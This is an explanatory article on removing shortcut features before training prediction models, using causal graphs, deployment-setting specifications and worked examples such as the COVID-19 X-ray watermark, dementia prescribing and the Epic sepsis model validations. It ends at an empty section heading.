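# Removing shortcut features before training with expert causal knowledge

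## The procedure, the argument for it and the causal terms it uses

Removing shortcut features before training is a method for building prediction models that stay accurate outside the places that supplied their data. A prediction model is a computer program that uses recorded information to estimate something unknown, called the prediction target, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each piece of recorded information is a feature, such as a column in a table of patients or a mark on an image. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its estimates fit past cases with known answers. At deployment, people use the trained model on new cases. Problems arise when a feature that was associated with the target in the training cases is no longer associated with it at deployment. Before training, developers ask experts to identify these shortcut features, then delete them from the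 data so that the model never receives them.

### The watermark and the three steps

Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, explain the method through an imagined case. Developers use chest X-rays from four hospitals to train a deep learning model (a many-layered neural network that works directly from the pixels) to predict whether a patient has COVID-19. They hope the model will rely on signs of illness that physicians look for, such as the cloudy areas called lung opacity. But some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and a watermark in the corner of each X-ray identifies the hospital that took it. A watermark from a hospital with many cases therefore indicates a higher chance of infection, and the model also learns this association. A fifth hospital, which prints no watermark, then adopts the model.

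An invented example shows how the error arises. Suppose that each of the four hospitals contributes 1,000 X-rays, that 400 patients at the first hospital and 100 at each of the others have COVID-19, and that only the first hospital prints a watermark. At every hospital, lung opacity appears in 60% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. At the first hospital, 240 infected and 60 uninfected patients have lung opacity, so a patient whose X-ray shows both opacity and a watermark has an 80% chance of having COVID-19. At the other three hospitals combined, the counts are 180 and 270, so a patient whose X-ray shows opacity but no watermark has a 40% chance. Both figures are correct for the training data. But if the fifth hospital has the same share of infected patients as the first, its patients with lung opacity also have an 80% chance of infection, and the model predicts 40% because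 their X-rays have no watermark.

Bellamy and colleagues based the story on real models that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee describe in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Those models relied partly on the markers that show left and right on X-rays. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a real pneumonia model that could tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. It did reasonably well in training by identifying the hospital and combining that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia.

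Bellamy and colleagues derive a three-step procedure from the watermark case. First, developers specify the deployment settings, meaning the places, periods, populations and ways of working in which they expect people to use the model. Second, they use expert causal knowledge to identify the shortcut features, roughly those whose link to the target will not hold across the training and deployment settings. Third, they exclude these features from the data before training. Excluding the watermark can be as simple as cropping it out of every X-ray. Developers keep lung opacity because COVID-19 clouds the lungs regardless of which hospital takes the X-ray.

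Developers can tell whether a feature is a shortcut only after they have specified where the model will be used. If the developers had meant the model only for the original four hospitals, and those hospitals had kept their watermarks and their share of cases, the watermark would have remained a useful feature. The procedure also departs from the usual practice in deep learning, which is to give the model as many features as possible and use the data to determine which ones matter.

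### Causal graphs, paths and conditioning

Identifying shortcut features requires a way to write down what causes what, usually a causal graph. This is a diagram of variables (anything that can differ from case to case) with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, define a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is perturbed. For example, an arrow from a thermostat's setting to the temperature of a room means that turning the dial warms the room. No arrow runs the other way, because lighting a fire in the room doesn't move the dial. The arrows must not form a loop, which is why the technical name is directed acyclic graph.

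Greenland and Pearl (2017) point out in *Causal Diagrams* that whether a cause is "direct" depends on how much detail the graph contains. The single arrow that Bellamy and colleagues draw from COVID-19 to the watermark stands for two steps, in which infection affects which hospital admits the patient and the hospital determines the watermark. A missing arrow also carries information. Their graph has none between COVID-19 and the number of ribs visible on the X-ray, because the infection does not alter the skeleton.

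A path is any route through the graph from one variable to another, with or against the arrows. If a path is open, knowing the variable at one end should help in guessing the variable at the other. The simplest open path is a chain. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) gives the example of regular exercise lowering cholesterol, which in turn reduces the risk of a heart attack. Knowing only how much a person exercises therefore helps in guessing that person's risk.

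A path can also be open because its two ends share a common cause. Bashir and colleagues imagine a study that repeatedly finds that people without gum disease own more bookshelves. Richer and better educated people tend to own more books and to see a dentist more regularly, so social position affects both. Buying a bookshelf would not treat gum disease, but counting bookshelves would still be a workable way to predict it. Because a feature can predict the target without causing it, the procedure does not limit developers to keeping causes, and instead has them judge whether the link between feature and target will last.

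Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed, either by looking only at cases that share one value or by adjusting for it statistically. If the researchers compare only people of the same social position, the association between shelves and gums disappears, because conditioning on the common cause closes the path. Conditioning on the middle variable of a chain also closes the path. Among people with identical cholesterol, exercise no longer predicts heart attacks through cholesterol, though it may through other routes.

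The effect can be large enough to reverse an association. Glymour reprints results for two of the three types of kidney stone treatment that a 1986 study compared. Over all patients, open surgery succeeded in 78.0% of cases and a newer, less aggressive procedure in 82.6%. Yet open surgery did better both among patients with small stones (93.1% to 86.7%) and among patients with large stones (73.0% to 68.8%). Doctors had tended to choose the newer procedure for small stones, which are easier to clear, so stone size was a common cause of treatment and success. A model given only the treatment would correctly predict more success for the newer procedure in those records. That prediction would be wrong at a hospital that had the same mix of stones but chose treatments at random, because the success rates for each stone size imply that about 83% of open operations would succeed there, compared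 with 78% of the newer procedures.

Colliders work in the opposite way. A collider is a variable on a path where two arrowheads meet, which makes it a common effect of its two neighbours, and it closes the path unless someone conditions on it. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives an everyday example in which ear infections and throat infections occur independently of each other. Among visitors to an ear, nose and throat clinic, the two are associated, because a visitor with healthy ears must have come for some other reason, quite likely a sore throat. Looking only at clinic visitors conditions on a common effect of both infections and opens the path between them. Greenland and Pearl explain this with arithmetic, which two coin tosses can illustrate. The coins are independent, but once someone reveals that exactly one landed heads, anyone who sees the first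 coin can work out the second.

Conditioning on an effect of a collider also opens the path. Diet and exercise both influence weight, and weight influences clothing size, so restricting a study to people of one clothing size can create an association between diet and exercise, just as restricting it to people of one weight can. A path is open when, for each collider along it, the analyst has conditioned on the collider or one of its effects, and has conditioned on nothing else along the path. Otherwise, the path is closed. Two variables with an open path between them should be associated, but may not be, because the influences along two open paths can cancel out.

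These rules matter for prediction because a model estimates the probability of the target given all the features it receives. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018), in *Counterfactual Normalization*, consider a hospital that screens for meningitis, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously. Beta blockers, a common heart medicine, also lower blood pressure, so blood pressure is a collider between the disease and the drug. Once the model receives the blood pressure reading, the prescription record becomes informative about meningitis through this collider, because low pressure is more likely to be due to the disease if the patient takes no beta blockers. Adding or removing one feature can therefore change how informative another is about the target.

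Data collection may condition on a variable before any developer sees the records. Glymour notes that early in the pandemic, COVID-19 tests went mainly to severe cases in hospital and to health workers, who were tested often because of their exposure. Occupation and severity both affected who got tested, which made testing a collider, and health work appeared to protect against severe disease among the people tested. A model trained on those records could have learned this association quite accurately, only for the association to disappear once testing became general.

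### The argument in six premises

Bellamy and colleagues argue for the procedure in a short essay that reports no experiment and leaves some steps of the argument implicit. The full argument needs six premises.

1. A flexible model uses any feature associated with the target. Given enough data, a deep learning model will discard a feature such as the number of ribs, which no open path connects to COVID-19. It will take up both lung opacity and the watermark, since each of them improves its fit to the training cases.

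2. Training data alone do not show which associations will last, and causal knowledge can. In the figures from the four hospitals, nothing identifies the watermark as the fragile feature. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, give a general reason: two causal graphs can fit exactly the same data and yet call for different conclusions about a new setting. They imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to apply in New York, where people's language skills differ. If New Yorkers merely acquire those skills younger, the difference has no bearing on the treatment. If it arises because one population is older, it may matter a good deal, since age can alter how people respond. The language scores look the same either way. Size does not cure this, according to Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for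 Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, because even a model trained on a very large dataset can fail if the deployment setting differs from the training one.

3. Developers can say where the model will be used. They need not name every hospital, but the description has to be definite enough for someone to ask, of each feature, whether its link to the target will survive there.

4. Experts can tell which paths will break. With the watermark this takes only the knowledge that hospitals mark their X-rays differently. Pearl and Bareinboim make a similar assumption for their own theory, that the learner knows at least qualitatively where two settings may differ, and they concede that in practice such knowledge may be partial.

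5. Exclusion removes the feature's influence. A model that never receives the corner of the image cannot respond to what was printed there. The premise also requires that nothing left in the X-ray allows the model to recover the same information.

6. The model then predicts better where it is used. This is a stronger claim than that its accuracy will vary less from place to place. Exclusion gives up information that was useful in training, and the premise is that deployment repays the loss. In the invented figures, a model without the watermark would pool all four hospitals and estimate a 56% chance of COVID-19 for any patient with cloudy lungs. At a fifth hospital where the true chance is 80%, that is a better estimate than 40%. At one with as few cases as the other three, where the true chance is 40%, it would be a worse one, so the premise needs evidence of its own.

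The reason to remove shortcut features before training comes from an older line of research. Without that reason, a developer could accept that flexible models pick up fragile associations and still prefer to correct the model after collecting data from the new hospital.

### Where the idea comes from

That research began with the question of when an experimental result from one population holds in another, which Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability. They complained that earlier writing on the subject mostly listed things that could go wrong, and they wanted formal conditions under which a transfer is legitimate. They use a selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism differs between the two settings. Where there is no marker, the mechanism is assumed to be the same in both. A graph with markers on every variable would permit no transfer.

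Where the markers fall determines what the analyst may reuse. Suppose that New York differs from Los Angeles only in the ages of its people, and that the effect of the treatment within each age group is the same in both cities. The analyst can then keep the effects measured in Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if doctors give everyone treatment x. The right side multiplies the probability of that outcome in each age group z, taken from the Los Angeles trial, by the group's share of New Yorkers, then adds the results. If the treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and half of New Yorkers are older, the formula gives 20%. Pearl and Bareinboim applied the same reasoning to ordinary prediction, including the transfer of a classifier, and wrote that machine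 learning researchers had rarely used prior causal knowledge to guide learning.

Subbaswamy and Saria turned this into a way of building prediction models. They were concerned with dataset shift, meaning systematic differences between the data used to build a model and the data it later receives. Most existing remedies were what they called reactive, because they needed samples from the new setting to correct the model for it. A hospital that has not yet adopted a model may have no such samples. Subbaswamy and Saria proposed a proactive approach, which was to draw the causal graph, find the variables connected to the target through relationships that may change, and remove those variables before training. Transportability carries an estimate from known settings to a particular new one, whereas they wanted a single model that would work in the original setting and in others not yet seen.

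Instead of deleting a variable, their method sometimes replaces it with an adjusted version, such as the blood pressure a patient would have had without the drug, to keep the part of the information that should last. The rule of removing features with unreliable paths was therefore already in print when, four years later, Bellamy and colleagues described their essay as the first attempt to define shortcut features by their causal relationship with the target. They added a definition at the level of the individual feature, which they considered the most useful level for epidemiologists, and a simple procedure that requires only two cropping tools and someone who knows the hospitals.

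## Specifying the settings in which a model will be used

As with the watermark, whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the deployment settings, so developers specify those settings first. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. One possible feature is a prescription for donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, while others prescribe it at the first signs.

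Suppose two such clinics each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom will have severe dementia within two years. The clinic that waits gives donepezil to 160 of those 200 and to 80 of the other 800, so 67% of its patients on the drug go on to severe dementia. The clinic that prescribes early gives it to 160 of the 200 and to 480 of the others, so 25% of its patients on the drug do. The prescription is a strong and reliable feature if the developers intend the model only for clinics that wait, but it is a shortcut if they intend the model for both kinds of clinic, even though the drug and the disease are the same in either case.

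### What a usable specification contains

A usable specification covers the sites, period, population and equipment, how staff record information, when the model makes its prediction, and who acts on it. "For use in hospitals" is too vague, because no expert could judge whether a feature's link to the target holds in every hospital. For an alert that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the specification might limit the model to adults in the emergency departments and general wards of four named hospitals, until the next change of record system. Vital signs would come from two listed makes of monitor, and sepsis would be defined by the current international definition. The model would produce a score every 15 minutes until a clinician first suspects sepsis, and a ward nurse would read the score and decide whether to call a doctor.

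*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) lists five respects in which a clinical model may have to generalize to new patients: calendar time, geography, data collection methods, disease severity and length of follow-up. The list is a good start, but it has no separate entry for when the prediction is made or who acts on it.

Butler and colleagues group the differences between settings by source. Population-level shifts are changes in who the patients are. A model built on hospital admissions may give the wrong risks in a general practitioner's surgery, where patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease and no doctor has yet selected them for referral. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, describe a similar risk in a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer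 from CT scans, whose data came from smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. In a broader population, a model could mistake signs of another disease for cancer. Dockès and colleagues add that testing on a second dataset may not reveal the problem, because the kinds of patient missing from one study are often hard for other studies to recruit too.

Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts arise from how institutions treat, admit and measure people. The two donepezil policies are an example of an exposure shift. As an example of an observation-level shift, Butler and colleagues mention a model trained on body mass index measured by clinic staff and then given less accurate figures reported by patients. They also imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there give different readings for the same patient. Calibrating the monitors is the right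 remedy in that case, so a specification that lists equipment can keep developers from discarding a useful feature.

Definition-level shifts change what a recorded term means. The third international definition of sepsis, for example, moved the emphasis of the second from signs of inflammation to failing organs, which changed which patients counted as having sepsis. Changes to diagnosis codes can have a similar effect. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at one US medical center between 2008 and 2019. They trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on every year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital replaced a system of about 13,000 codes with one of about 68,000, and they linked the change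 to a loss of performance. Merging the codes beforehand into broad categories common to both systems had not removed the problem.

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that these groups overlap. The groups are most useful as reminders, because developers who have thought only about differences between patients may forget that a laboratory or a coding office can also change the data.

### Recording the specification in a causal graph

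Once developers have a specification, they can add it to the causal graph with shift variables. A shift variable is a node whose value identifies a setting. For example, 1 could stand for clinics that prescribe late and 2 for clinics that prescribe early. The variable has no probability distribution, because its values are only labels. Butler and colleagues draw it as a square, and an arrow from the square to another variable means that the way this other variable arises may differ between settings. Shift variables serve the same purpose as the markers in Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams, and one shift variable can distinguish any number of settings.

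In the dementia example, the loss of nerve cells, which nobody observes directly, affects three things: whether the patient develops severe dementia, whether a doctor prescribes donepezil, and the level of a biological marker called p-tau217. The clinic's policy affects only the prescription:

policy → prescription ← nerve cell loss → severe dementia

nerve cell loss → p-tau217

If s is the policy, P(prescription | nerve cell loss) depends on s, but P(p-tau217 | nerve cell loss) does not. Omitting an arrow from the policy to p-tau217 is therefore a substantive claim that a specialist can dispute. If the clinics used laboratory tests that gave different readings, the graph would need another square for the test, with an arrow to the recorded p-tau217 level.

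A change in policy can also alter a feature that nobody at the clinic controls. Butler and colleagues consider a model that detects lung cancer partly from weight loss. If a health service extends screening to more age groups and to people who have never smoked, doctors will find some cancers earlier, when patients have lost less weight. The graph then needs an arrow from the screening policy to weight loss, which a developer who listed only the sites and equipment would miss.

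### Sepsis alerts and the moment of prediction

Sepsis alerts show what can happen when the specification leaves out when the model will make its predictions. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before staff have recognized the condition. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems, which also sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

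*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.63. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

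Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh thought the question Epic had studied was less useful to a hospital, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

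Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested the timing in 77,582 hospitalizations at the same center, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, each of which suggests that someone suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and moved the cut-off progressively earlier.

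| Scores included | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only scores before the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A clinician's order is a poor input for such an alert because clinicians place it because they already suspect sepsis, and the alert is meant to come before that suspicion. Orders are therefore closely associated with sepsis in records that cover a whole hospital stay, but during the hours when a warning would be most useful, nobody has placed one yet. A model that relies on orders may even lower a patient's score when there is no order, and so give low scores to the patients whom clinicians have overlooked. Orders could be a sound input for a model with a different specified use, such as counting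 the day's sepsis cases for a hospital's statistics.

Reliance on orders probably does not explain the whole decline. Early in a stay, the model has less information of every kind. The median patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion, against 79 on meeting the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order, the comparison model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall for Epic's model is consistent with it depending partly on clinicians' behavior. But the comparison model was also close to chance before the first order, so leaving out the orders did not by itself produce a useful early warning.

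Other hospitals obtained better results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for external tests of the first version. Differences between patients may be one reason. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic replied to Kamran and colleagues that other organizations had used the same model in different workflows and found benefits for patients. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, found that emergency patients flagged by the algorithm received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the warning, and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert can evidently speed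 up treatment in an emergency department even if it adds little to what clinicians on a ward already suspect, so a specification needs to name the place and the person who acts on the alert.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the new version's range slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognizing sepsis, depending on the health system.

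This is a large improvement at the moment that matters, but the comparison does not show how much of it came from removing a shortcut. Wong, Currey and colleagues list the use of antibiotics as an input among the first version's likely weaknesses, and they write that the second version addressed earlier concerns about method. Epic also changed the type of algorithm and allowed each health system to tune the model on its own past records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic adopted the current international definition of sepsis as well. Any of these changes could account for part of the gain. False alarms also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis.

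### What rules and guidelines ask for

The EU's AI Act requires part of a specification of the settings. Under Article 10(4), the data used to develop a high-risk AI system must take account of the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use, as far as its purpose requires. A developer could meet this requirement by collecting data from suitable hospitals, without explaining why any feature should keep its link to the target there. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

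Medical researchers have more detailed guidance. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, authors should describe the target population, intended purpose and intended users. They should also report how they defined and chose their features, though Butler and colleagues point out that the checklist leaves the reasoning behind the choice to the investigators.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a tool for judging the quality of such studies. Reviewers use it to consider whether a study's participants, features and outcome fit the use they have in mind. The 2019 version, PROBAST, also included a question about whether every feature would be available when people were meant to use the model. This is close to the question that matters for sepsis, but antibiotic orders could pass it, because the record shows at any moment whether an order exists.

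In 2022, Sperrin and colleagues proposed "targeted validation", which means testing a model on data that represent its intended population and setting. Researchers must specify that population and setting before they can run the test. Targeted validation would have exposed the first sepsis model's weakness if the test had excluded scores from after the first order. But it happens only after a model has been built, and it measures performance but does not show why a feature predicts the target. None of these four sources requires the causal reasons that Bellamy and colleagues want from experts before training.

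### When the settings are hard to specify

The argument for removing shortcut features assumes that developers can say where people will use the model, but the range of settings may be so wide that no feature can be kept. Each additional country, ward or type of equipment can add arrows from the shift variables in the causal graph, until every candidate feature has an unreliable link to the target. Excluding them all would leave a model that gives everyone the same average risk, and even that average could be wrong. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, between 2.2% and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis, so no single average would have suited them all.

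Butler and colleagues accept that some problems have no adequate solution. They also note that a weak shift may do little harm, so a somewhat unstable feature could be worth keeping. In the dementia example, they suggest stress tests to find out how much accuracy the model would lose if prescribing policies changed. Developers can also divide the settings into groups and build a model for each. Epic does roughly this by letting each health system tune the sepsis model. Staff must also use the scores in a way that fits their own setting. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that borrowed the other's threshold could miss many patients. The range of settings is even wider for a general-purpose language model, which people may use for almost anything.

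Some settings are impossible to foresee. Nobody working with records from 2013 to 2015 could have listed COVID-19 among the conditions that a sepsis model's patients would have. The disease did not have its own diagnosis code until April 2020, and hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. An unforeseen setting can affect some aspects of a model's performance more than others. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which Epic's model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, even though the number of alerts differed greatly between the two groups.

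A specification can allow for unexpected changes by stating when it stops applying, for example when diagnosis codes change or a new disease appears. Hospitals can watch for less obvious changes by comparing each year's records with those of earlier years, as Fernández-Narro and colleagues did. This comparison can show that the data have changed, but experts still have to work out which features remain reliable. It also requires records from the new period, and the model may already have made poor predictions by the time those are available.

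Deploying a model can also change its setting. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would develop sepsis without an alert, and that alerts lead to treatment that prevents 30 of those cases. Later records would show a risk of 30%, so a model trained on them would underestimate the danger of leaving such patients untreated. Treatment can have this effect even without alerts. A well-known pneumonia model associated asthma with a lower risk of death because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care.

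Alerts may also create apparent cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs had begun to fail. They acknowledge that alerts may have prompted some of those orders and so made the model look more accurate. They were reassured that the rate of sepsis did not differ significantly from earlier years and that all four health systems had already used alerts from the first version. But the rate could have stayed the same even if alerts changed which patients received the diagnosis. The comparison between versions may also favor the new one, because staff saw its alerts during the study while the old version ran without alerting them.

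Developers can partly address this problem by specifying whether staff will see the model's output and treating silent and live use as different settings. The causal graph can represent the feedback without a loop if each variable is tied to a specific time. For example, an alert at two o'clock affects an order at three, which affects the score at four. Experts then have to judge how clinicians will respond to a model they have not yet used.

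## What makes a feature a shortcut

Once developers have specified the settings, they can classify each feature by the open paths that link it to the target. Bellamy and colleagues use three classes. A non-shortcut feature, such as lung opacity, is linked to the target only by open paths that are conserved across the training and deployment settings. A shortcut feature, such as the watermark, has at least one open path that is not conserved. An irrelevant feature, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the target in the training data.

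One unreliable path makes a feature a shortcut, even if its other paths are reliable. Suppose a patient's notes record whether they have a cough. COVID-19 causes coughing everywhere, but one hospital also sends suspected cases to a ward whose staff write down every cough. The record then has a second path to the disease, through the ward, which makes it a shortcut for any hospital without such a ward. Excluding the record would remove the shortcut but also discard information about a real symptom.

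A feature's class can also depend on which other features the model receives, as with the beta blocker prescription in the meningitis example, so experts have to judge features together. Bellamy and colleagues call their classification "qualitative" and "informal" because they do not say how much a path may change before it stops being conserved.

### Causal structures that produce shortcuts

The watermark is an effect of the target. Bellamy and colleagues also draw graphs in which the shortcut causes the target or shares a cause with it.

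The donepezil prescription and the target share a cause, the loss of nerve cells. With the figures used earlier for two clinics of 1,000 patients, a model trained at the clinic that prescribes late would predict a 67% risk for patients on the drug and a 5% risk for the rest. At the clinic that prescribes early, 640 patients take the drug, so the model would predict about 446 cases of severe dementia when only 200 will occur. Butler and colleagues recommend leaving out the prescription and predicting from the biomarker p-tau217 alone, unless developers already have data from the new clinic and can adjust for its prescribing policy.

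This case also shows that a path's arrows must have the same strength in both settings for the path to count as conserved. Both clinics have the same path from prescription to nerve cell loss to dementia, but one arrow differs in strength. If the arrows only had to be present in both clinics, the path would count as conserved and the prescription would not be a shortcut. Bellamy and colleagues allow for differences in strength, since they treat the disappearance of an arrow as the most extreme way part of a path can differ.

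A shortcut can also be a cause of the target. For example, working in a shipyard that uses asbestos causes lung disease, but working in one that uses safer materials may not. A model trained on records from the first yard would overestimate the risk at the second, even though it had learned a true causal effect.

Bellamy and colleagues mention that paths through colliders can produce shortcuts too, but do not work through a case. Butler and colleagues supply one, a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will return to hospital. They treat readmission as a stand-in for the severity of the heart failure, and one of the features is severe asthma. The two conditions are independent in the general population, but both make admission more likely:

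severe heart failure → admission ← severe asthma

A community hospital adopts a model trained on data from a specialized hospital with stricter admission criteria. The training data cover only admitted patients, so they condition on admission, which is the collider. Among these patients, those without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, because something else had to justify their admission. The model would therefore learn that asthma protects against readmission.

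The association depends on the admission policy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that of 1,000 people with heart failure, 200 have it severely and 200 have severe asthma, with 40 people in both groups. Both hospitals admit everyone with at least one severe condition. Of the remaining 640 people, the specialized hospital admits 10% and the community hospital admits 50%.

| Group | Severe heart failure among those with asthma | Severe heart failure among those without asthma |
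|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 20% | 20% |
| Admitted to the specialized hospital | 20% | 71% |
| Admitted to the community hospital | 20% | 33% |

Instead of dropping asthma, Butler and colleagues suggest weighting each training case by one divided by its probability of admission. In this example, each of the 64 patients admitted with neither severe condition would count as ten people, which restores the 20% figure and removes the association with asthma. Calculating the weights requires data on people the hospital turned away. The weighted model would also describe everyone with heart failure, but the community hospital will use it on admitted patients. For admitted patients without asthma, it would predict 20%, while the true figure is 33%.

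Dropping asthma does not make the estimates correct either. A model without it would give every patient a risk of 47%, the average at the specialized hospital, but the average at the community hospital is 29%. The same problem also affects features that nobody would call shortcuts.

### Why a conserved path is not enough

Suppose hospital A prints a watermark on every X-ray and 40% of its patients have COVID-19, while hospital B prints no watermark and 5% of its patients have the disease. For a model trained on both, the watermark alone raises the estimated probability of COVID-19 from 5% to 40%. At a third hospital, either every X-ray has a mark or none does, so the watermark can't help distinguish infected patients from uninfected ones.

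Lung opacity, by contrast, appears in 70% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients at every hospital. Its path to COVID-19 is fully conserved. But a patient with opacity has an 82% chance of COVID-19 at hospital A, where 280 infected and 60 uninfected patients out of 1,000 have opacity, and a 27% chance at hospital B, where the counts are 35 and 95 out of 1,000.

The reason is easiest to see in odds, which compare the number of infected patients with the number of uninfected ones:

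odds given the feature = odds beforehand × P(feature | target) / P(feature | no target)

Lung opacity appears in 70% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so finding it multiplies the odds of disease by 7 at both hospitals. The odds rise from 2:3 to 14:3 at hospital A and from 1:19 to 7:19 at hospital B. The starting odds differ because they depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

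A conserved path therefore does not guarantee a stable probability. This problem occurs in the original watermark example, where the watermark is informative only because the hospitals differ in prevalence. Butler and colleagues call such a difference label shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call it prevalence shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, and list it among the main reasons a medical model can fail outside the laboratory.

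If developers want to rely on the model's probabilities, the informal definition must also require that prevalence be the same in every setting or that someone recalibrate the model for each one. Suppose developers crop out the watermark and train on equal numbers of patients from hospitals A and B. The model then gives any patient with lung opacity a 67% chance of having COVID-19, which is too low for hospital A and far too high for hospital B. If a third hospital knows that 10% of its patients have COVID-19, it can replace the training odds of 22.5 to 77.5 with odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 7, the likelihood ratio for lung opacity, gives odds of 7 to 9, or a 44% chance, which is correct for that hospital.

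Whether recalibration matters depends on how people use the model. A change in prevalence multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it does not change how a model ranks patients within one hospital. But a rule such as "isolate anyone with a risk above 50%" would apply to patients with opacity at hospital A and not at hospital B.

The direction of the arrow determines when this difficulty arises. Castro and colleagues call a prediction causal if it runs from cause to effect and anticausal if it runs from effect to cause, as when a model infers a disease from an image. To tell which it is, they imagine editing the image and check whether the label would change. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so predicting that result is anticausal. But it could change the label a doctor assigns from the photograph, so predicting that label is causal.

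In causal prediction, changing how common the feature is does not change the probability of the target given the feature, as long as the mechanism stays the same and nothing confounds the relationship. Suppose smokers have a 15% risk of lung cancer and other people have a 1% risk. If the share of smokers rises from 10% to 50%, overall prevalence rises from 2.4% to 8%, but a model that predicts 15% for smokers and 1% for everyone else is still correct. Recalibrating it to the new prevalence would introduce an error.

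When the feature and target share a cause, knowing the target's new prevalence may not be enough to correct a prediction. Suppose that 90% of patients with nerve cell loss have a high level of p-tau217, compared with 10% of other patients, and that 60% of those with nerve cell loss develop severe dementia, compared with 5% of the others. At a clinic where half of the patients have nerve cell loss, patients with a high level of p-tau217 have a 55% risk of severe dementia. At a clinic where a tenth do, the risk is 33%. Recalibrating the first clinic's estimate to the second clinic's overall rate of severe dementia gives 23%, which is too low. The causal arrows are the same at both clinics, but nerve cell loss is rarer at the second, which changes the mix of patients within the groups with and without severe dementia.

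A stricter requirement is that the features form a stable set, meaning that the probability of the target given the features is the same in every setting. Lung opacity is a non-shortcut feature, but it is not a stable set by itself for hospitals A and B.

### Other meanings of "shortcut"

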